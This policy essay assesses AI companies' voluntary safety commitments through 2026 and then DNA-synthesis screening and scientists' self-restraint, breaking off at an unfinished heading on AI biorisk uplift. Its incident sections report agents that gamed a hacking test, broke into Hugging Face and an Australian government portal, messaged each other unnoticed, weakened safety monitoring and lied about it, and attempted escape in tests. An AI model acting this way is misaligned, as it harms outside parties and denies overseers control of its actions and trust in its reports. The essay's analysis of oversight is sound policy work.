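Voluntary rules have been the main check on American frontier developers since 2023, so there are more than three years of conduct to judge. Companies have good reasons to be careful when it requires little sacrifice, because customers dislike faulty products. The harder test of private control is whether they hold back when doing so would lose them money, sales or their lead over a rival.

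### Promises at the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Suleyman's Inflection, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. They agreed, for instance, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to tell governments and one another about risks, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to publish their models' abilities and limits. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

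Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Inflection, scored zero.

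A score of zero here means that a company published no evidence, though it may still have acted. Companies may have sound reasons to keep their security measures private, and some signatories build few models of their own. The promises also covered only models more powerful than the best of 2023 or, for the companies that signed in September, more powerful than their own best, so a company that never built such a model had very little to do under them. The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything, because the top scorers might have done the same work without them.

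That month OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Safety frameworks were supposed to be firmer than promises. Each one sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, so that a company decides what it will do before it has a valuable new model to sell. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under this policy, if a model became able to help make dangerous weapons, for example, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause development if it could not provide them.

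Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must cover development as well.

The frameworks have done some good. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed its engineers to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company switched on in May 2025. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such frameworks, so the voluntary practice gave legislators a model.

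But on 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also admitted that its thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high either. More powerful models were available before the longer laboratory trials ended.

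The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and turns many of the stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also promises to publish a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding". Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

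Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that the commitment gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They disliked the change at first but warmed to it because they thought it more honest than keeping a promise the company would probably break. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical, and sees Anthropic as giving up fixed barriers in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

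Both readings are fair, and both weaken the case for relying on self-restraint. Anthropic had gone further than any rival in restricting itself, and it removed the restriction before it ever had to pause. Its explanation resembles the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. Williams and Freund add that a company that believes this explanation should be pressing harder for regulation.

### Boards with a duty beyond profit

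A framework depends on the people who can enforce it, and both leading companies tried to keep that power from investors. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and left the non-profit's board in charge, with a duty to humanity instead of to shareholders.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying without giving details that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire any employee who left, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to do so. Many had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

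The episode is a poor test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. Whatever its reasons, the board had clear legal authority but could not enforce its decision, because the staff could rebuild the company elsewhere, as Inflection's did at Microsoft a few months later.

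OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 removed the limits on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, required that a safety committee of the foundation's board be able to halt a release, and that the directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety matters. OpenAI's strongest internal check is therefore due in good part to public officials who could block the reorganisation. It is unclear how often the committee uses its power to halt releases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the committee "may" oversee decisions about moving a model from one stage to the next.

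Anthropic's equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the directors and may not hold company stock directly. Fortune reported, from the filing for Anthropic's stock offering in October 2026, that a single share held through a company belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Since February, the Trust has also had to approve the Risk Report, along with the board, when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its model's danger with what rivals already offer.

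This protects the company from outside shareholders who want faster profits. It does much less to restrain founders and trustees who sincerely believe that a careful company has to stay ahead of its competitors. The Trust's strongest power is to replace directors, which is less direct than the power OpenAI's board used in 2023 to fire its chief executive. No public dispute has yet shown whether Anthropic's staff and investors would accept a decision they strongly opposed.

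### When companies held back

The best evidence for self-restraint comes from 2026, when both companies held back models, training or findings that they could have used.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Two months, until a version with filters went on sale |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
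| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor in November |
| December | Both | Details of weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Still withheld |

Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could fix flaws before criminals had a similar model. Willison, an independent developer, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

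This case is convincing partly because no scandal had forced Anthropic to act. It gave up two months of general sales of its strongest model, although it also gained publicity for having a model too dangerous to sell. Its safety framework does not explain the decision, because Anthropic had removed the framework's references to cyber operations in February, without giving a reason, six weeks before it restricted Mythos because of the model's cyber abilities. The decision depended on the managers' good judgement, which outsiders cannot count on as they could on a rule.

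OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence for frameworks. On 7 August the company decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and its framework required it to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its training, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

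Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests it may have been the first time any frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. The pause was partial, since other research and product work continued, and Astra was on sale by late September. In August, Axios wrote of both companies that "neither is stopping".

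OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint than it first seems. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to continue without a user's permission. Altman told CNBC that the decision was a normal one because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads its customers is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel the release as well as a safety one. The decision still put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, since Anthropic had just released a strong new model.

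In December the two companies jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and published no methods. This was plainly right, but it is an easy case, because withholding the methods meant giving up scientific credit but very little revenue, and the announcement still showed everyone how capable the unreleased models were.

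### A call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, three days after news broke of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards that would limit the speed of progress. He also wanted governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He made one promise that did not depend on anyone else, which was to give independent evaluators permanent access inside Anthropic, much like an employee's, to check its practices and report incidents (Herrera, 2026, *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety*).

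Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed Amodei, according to Financial Express, while Mark Zuckerberg thought each company should judge its own risks and set its own pace. Suleyman supported coordination but listed what the plan still lacked, such as a neutral evaluator and an agreed meaning of "embedded". American antitrust law is also an obstacle unless the government consents.

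Within two weeks of the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and in November it released Fable 5.2. These releases do not make Amodei a hypocrite, since he was asking everyone to slow down together. But Anthropic gave up much less with the essay than OpenAI did in the August pause.

Anthropic's finances make a unilateral stop even harder. Jeffrey Sachs notes in Common Dreams that the company's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Its non-cancellable computing commitments, spread evenly over ten years, come to about $800 million a week, whether or not the machines are training anything. A pause would not waste the whole sum, because Anthropic could use idle chips to serve customers, but managers who pause for a month now have to explain the bill to public shareholders.

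### Agents on other people's systems

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to improve their score on a hacking test. They also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The agents had been leaving one another messages for about two months before the break-in, and no one at OpenAI had noticed. OpenAI reported in August that it had accidentally trained the models to cheat and to communicate. Until then it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

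Anthropic reviewed its own logs only after OpenAI's disclosure, as Daalder observes, and found three occasions on which its models had got into the systems of companies unconnected to the tests. It has since reported a fourth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Axios adds that Anthropic's models had not broken out, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Meta has also reported an incident. OpenAI's disclosure helped expose problems at Anthropic, which is a point in favour of disclosure, but the intrusions had already happened and nobody had been looking for them.

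Companies sometimes took a long time to tell the outsiders affected. In June an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government and opened files that were not public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether OpenAI was unaware of the breach during those weeks or had not decided what to do about it, the government could not protect its system because a private company had the only record of the intrusion. Other agents posted on public websites 53 images that ChatGPT users had supplied, and some used American government sites in ways that OpenAI had not expected, though it did not regard those cases as breaches.

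OpenAI's agents had gone unnoticed for weeks in the spring, but the company's response had improved by September. On the 20th a research model reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shut-off then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

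Both companies have also published more than the law required. On 16 September OpenAI promised to investigate and report cases in which its models act against people's intentions. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) counts six cases that OpenAI had disclosed by then. A month later the total was 19, most of them from May or June. One later report described an agent that weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, an admission it would not have made just to look good.

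The published cases are a small sample. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many of them still secret. Many came from tests that try to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs in a test where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. But outsiders cannot tell how many of the unpublished cases were staged and how many, like the Australian one, involved someone else's computers.

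### Warnings from the staff

Employees are best placed to notice when a company is cutting corners, so it matters what happens to their warnings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of model testing months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives wanted the testing done quickly, and it went ahead without the appropriate checks.

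On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute the company's account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the affair had discouraged open disagreement. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

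Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI controls the investigation and the messages. A company with dangerous knowledge does have to control who shares it. But an evaluator depends on staff who will say more than the official summary does. Anyone at OpenAI who thinks of calling METR will now remember what happened to Korbak, and that could discourage them even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

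Six weeks later, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic had fears about the companies' unreleased models. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The companies have not released those models, which counts in their favour. But both have continued to develop them, and the July incident showed that a model can do damage from inside a laboratory.

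### Weighing the record

If self-restraint worked well, companies would keep a burdensome rule once it applied. They would find their own failures without being prompted by a rival's scandal, and tell victims within days. Staff could object without having to leave. The record is mixed on every count. OpenAI obeyed its Critical threshold, while Anthropic removed its pause commitment before it applied. The Mythos stop came before any scandal, but most of the others followed one. Detection improved within months, but only after the agents had reached outside systems.

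The two companies have shown that they will stop for days or weeks, on conditions they set themselves, and most readily when the fault is obvious or would annoy customers. No company is known to have given up its lead for long. Defenders of private control can reasonably reply that the government did no better here. American officials had no rule that would have caught any of these incidents sooner, and the companies disclosed several that nobody else knew about.

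The missing evidence could change this judgement in either direction. Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI announced that it was scrapping it, but they do not know which models went on sale over the objections of safety staff. They cannot count the incidents, compare rates between companies, or see how close a company came to a threshold before deciding that it had not crossed it. Companies may also have declined to train dangerous models without telling anyone, and so received no credit. As long as the companies hold all the data, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has behaved well or has only managed its public record well.

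### The joint commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers at length:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
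2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that the company puts problems right.

The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI improves on the promises of 2023 in one important way, by providing for outside checking. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered. The commitment may make the most difference at companies that had the fewest controls to begin with.

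Drawing on the earlier promises, Wang and colleagues recommended commitments that are precise and that the public can verify. The new agreement still falls short of those standards. It calls for "robust" controls without defining them, and the auditors report to the board, not to the public or any official. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a signed public promise might give it grounds to act. But Trump left the commission out of his list of agencies that would deal with wrongdoing.

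Much of the document also describes what the leading companies already had. OpenAI had a board safety committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its staff had given warnings. The committee could halt releases, but this didn't help because the agents did the damage during testing. The third layer could add more if evaluators can talk freely to the people who run the models. OpenAI dismissed its three researchers ten days after signing.

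Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least define the vague terms. The signatories also accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A short law could fill the largest gap by requiring that auditors' findings and serious incidents be reported to a public body within days, and by protecting employees who speak to the auditors. Several bills before Congress would require some of this.

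## How DNA suppliers and biologists have governed themselves

Biologists first agreed to put off a line of dangerous research in 1974. DNA suppliers began to write safety rules for themselves about twenty years before AI companies did so in 2023. Synthetic biology therefore has a longer record from which to judge whether the people who build a technology can also govern it.

### How a supplier checks an order

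Customers order online and pay by the letter. Most large suppliers check each order by a shared procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. The supplier records the customer's name, institution and address, and compares the name with government lists of people and organisations it may not trade with.
2. Software compares the sequence, and any protein it would encode, with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
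3. If the software finds a match, a human expert accepts the order, asks for more information or refuses.
4. For DNA from a regulated pathogen, staff confirm that the customer works at a genuine laboratory and ask what the DNA is for.
5. The supplier keeps its records for eight years and reports suspicious orders to the authorities.

The expert's review is the hard and expensive part. Harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous ones, so the software raises false alarms, and vaccine developers have good reasons to order genes from dangerous viruses. In 2010 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Suppliers and officials still disagree about which sequences need closer review.

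### How the consortium came about

In 2002 researchers in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a sample of the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the industry responded. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first suppliers to check its orders, agreed to try software that compared them with a list of dangerous pathogens, though no law required it to.

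Fear of bad laws helped spread the practice. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so loosely that the ban arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that an ordinary order could make them accomplices. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be harmless, delivered to a London address. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. It relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

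In 2009 the industry nearly settled on a weaker standard. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed checking orders automatically, with no human expert, against a preselected list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper than the code that a group of German suppliers was then finishing. Critics said the proposal was less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies dropped it by September.

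In November both companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept the human reviewer. The five founders made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes, according to the trade magazine GEN, so they could set the standard for most of the market. They had talked to the FBI and other agencies for more than three years beforehand, according to the IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

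Eight days after the consortium's announcement, the US government published draft guidance. The final version, in 2010, was also voluntary, and some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than companies had already adopted. In 2006 a federal advisory board had recommended requiring researchers with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screen, but the government did not write that rule until 2024.

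Since 2009 the consortium has revised its protocol three times, mostly to make it stricter. That is a better record than Anthropic's, which dropped its promise to pause before it had to give anything up to keep it. The consortium had 23 members by 2022 and, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), represents most of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. However, EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that companies must show they can screen when they join but are not tested again.

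### What outside tests found

In 2024 auditors reported that 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 consortium members, had sent them material related to the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that proteins redesigned by AI could evade some screening tools, and that after a software patch the tools missed 3 per cent of the dangerous orders.

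The consortium called the 2024 audit misleading because the suppliers knew that prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had placed the orders. One of the auditors, Kevin Esvelt, also founded SecureDNA, which offers screening software, and the two sides still disagree about how legitimate the buyer looked. Even by the consortium's account, the suppliers relied a good deal on the customer's reputation, and no public body routinely checked whether they had judged it well.

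The *Science* study is better evidence for self-governance. Staff from two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, were on the team that found the weakness, and the industry had a fix before anyone is known to have exploited it.

### Why a careful supplier can lose the order

Screening has come to make up a larger share of the price of an order, because the price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of an expert's time. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one order in a hundred needs expert review and each review costs $300, screening adds $3 to the average order. A supplier that skips the review can then undercut its rivals by 3 per cent on a $100 order and by 10 per cent on a $30 order. It can also deliver sooner and sell to customers whom others turn away.

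Suppliers that screen their orders pay for a benefit that everyone shares. An attack with synthetic DNA would damage the whole industry, whichever company had sold the DNA, so a supplier that doesn't screen still benefits when its rivals do. Economists call this free riding. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, argues in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when companies must choose between certain revenue and voluntary guidance, "someone will eventually decide that the money matters more."

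The number of suppliers outside the system suggests that he has a point. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only 69 of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. But researchers in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few African governments have clear rules on it.

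Both figures can be right, because a few large companies can make most of the world's synthetic genes while hundreds of small ones stay outside the consortium. The consortium's market share is the better measure of how many honest customers are screened. The number of suppliers outside it matters more for stopping a dishonest customer, who needs only one of them.

Cost and a lack of rules seem to keep more suppliers from screening orders than opposition does. Two non-profit groups now give away screening software, and SecureDNA's version encrypts each order so that customers do not have to reveal their designs. The free software makes it much cheaper for a small company to start screening, although someone still has to review the matches and question the customers.

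Desktop synthesisers could also weaken the system. These machines make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the manufacturer may check the buyer once and never see what the buyer makes. The safeguard then has to be in the machine, or in a service that the machine queries before each job. Building one in adds to the manufacturer's costs and annoys some customers, so manufacturers are tempted to leave it out, just as suppliers are tempted to skip screening.

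### The suppliers that asked for rules

Several suppliers have concluded that only a law can solve this problem. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed bills in Congress (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Suleyman of Microsoft AI, among the other signatories.

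Compulsory screening would make rivals bear the same cost. It could also protect a supplier in court, since a company that had followed the official standard could show that it took reasonable care. But it might favour large companies. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, because established suppliers can comply more easily than small ones. Suppliers that backed screening rules to gain this advantage would be what Andreessen calls bootleggers, people who support regulation because they profit from it.

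But the suppliers are asking for constraints that would also bind them. Gammack wants audits, penalties and objective standards for deciding which customers are legitimate, and he dismisses any rule without enforcement as a voluntary guideline. Free software and public standards would also keep costs down for small competitors. By comparison, the bill Anthropic circulated would have required the government to meet a long list of conditions before it could stop a model.

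### The law in December 2026

| Place | Measure | Whom it would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Recipients of federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers | Issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Every company selling synthetic DNA or desktop synthesisers in the country | Before the Senate |
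| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the Union | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

After an order from President Biden, the White House published a framework in 2024 under which federally funded researchers could buy only from DNA suppliers that declared they screened orders and customers. It was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues found that in the meantime some researchers were unsure which guidelines applied to them.

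The White House issued a stronger replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers can no longer simply declare that they comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, will set the standards, verify the screening tools and run mock attacks on both the tools and the suppliers. These checks could provide the regular tests that the consortium never required.

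A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. New desktop synthesisers will have to refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

But the policy has large gaps. It does not cover machines already in laboratories, and manufacturers do not have to offer to buy them back, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out to *Science*. The Chinese newspaper report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises the *Science* article, adds that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no assured funding. A later president could also withdraw the policy as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

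The biggest gap is in privately funded research. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private laboratories may find it simplest to screen all its customers, but one that sells only to private laboratories has little reason to screen.

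The Senate bill, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would close most of this gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* reports that it would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, and would use audits and adversarial tests to check compliance. The House also has a bipartisan bill. Neither bill is likely to pass before both lapse in January.

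An American law would also have some effect abroad, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. China has no national guidance on screening, though BGI, one of its largest suppliers, belongs to the consortium. The European proposal would bind every supplier in the European market and allow fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, but each member state would enforce it separately.

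Opinion has moved towards mandatory rules, though not everyone agrees. In 2010 Gronvall welcomed voluntary guidance and argued against anything stricter. In 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. A trade group replied that this was a job for the federal government, and the bill never reached a vote. Some specialists still regard screening as largely for show, since universities already supervise risky research. Gronvall calls it one tool among many, because people can alter or obtain pathogens in other ways, and she also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

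### Scientists who held back

Biologists have also restrained themselves when no company or law required it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, and to grow it in bacteria. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

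In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume the paused experiments. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, including special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. Many participants had resisted any rules at all. On the last evening lawyers told them that people harmed by an accident could sue, and by several accounts this helped persuade them.

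Asilomar worked because few laboratories could do such experiments, nearly all of them depended on public grants, and a pause of some months did them little harm. There were no products to sell yet. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines and made them a condition of its funding. The condition did not bind companies, but most complied anyway. No epidemic followed, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years.

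Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. His objection is the political argument against private control, and it applies to professors because they are no more accountable to the public than company managers are. The meeting's agenda also omitted biological weapons.

The most recent example concerns mirror-image bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror-image bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.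 The scientists asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, without strong evidence that it would be safe.

Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror-image cells, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. Restraint was easier because they thought a mirror-image bacterium was at least a decade away, and no company depended on making one. They could also allow the most useful work to continue, since mirror-image molecules that are not alive may make longer-lasting medicines. Decisions will get harder as research gets closer to a mirror-image cell. Researchers already disagree about whether to build a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it would help both drug developers and anyone trying to make a complete cell.

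Agreements of this kind fail when one determined person ignores them. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the children were born.

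### What the suppliers could not do alone

DNA suppliers have kept up their restraint for longer than the scientists at Asilomar had to, and in a competitive market where it costs them money every day. They introduced order screening when governments had only begun to discuss it, and they wrote much of what later became official guidance. But refusing a suspicious order costs a supplier little, whereas an AI company that withholds a model may lose billions, so the suppliers' record is weak evidence of how AI companies would behave under greater pressure.

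Voluntary rules reached only the companies that chose to follow them, even though little money was at stake. The consortium can reject an applicant that does not screen its orders, but it has no power over a supplier that never applies. Its members have asked Congress for that power. Until Congress acts, an American supplier that sells only to private customers has no general legal duty to screen its orders.

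## How much AI helps people make biological weapons

A DNA supplier that does no screening is dangerous only if some of its customers know how to use a dangerous sequence, and very few people do. Dario Amodei worries that AI will change this. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his warning that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If he is right, the risk of biological weapons is a strong reason to license AI models and keep the most capable weights private. If AI adds little to what a determined person could already do, that reason is weaker and open release looks safer.

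### What researchers measure

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they already had. In an uplift study, researchers give people the same task with and without the model and compare how well they do. A knowledge test cannot measure uplift because it only scores the model's answers. A beginner may never think to ask a question the model could answer, and may not notice when the model is wrong.

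In most uplift studies, people answer questions or write plans at a computer. Bench studies, in which people do laboratory work, are rarer and far more expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the term "real uplift" only for bench studies, because much of biology is hands-on skill that people learn over years of practice.

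### From mild uplift to beating the experts

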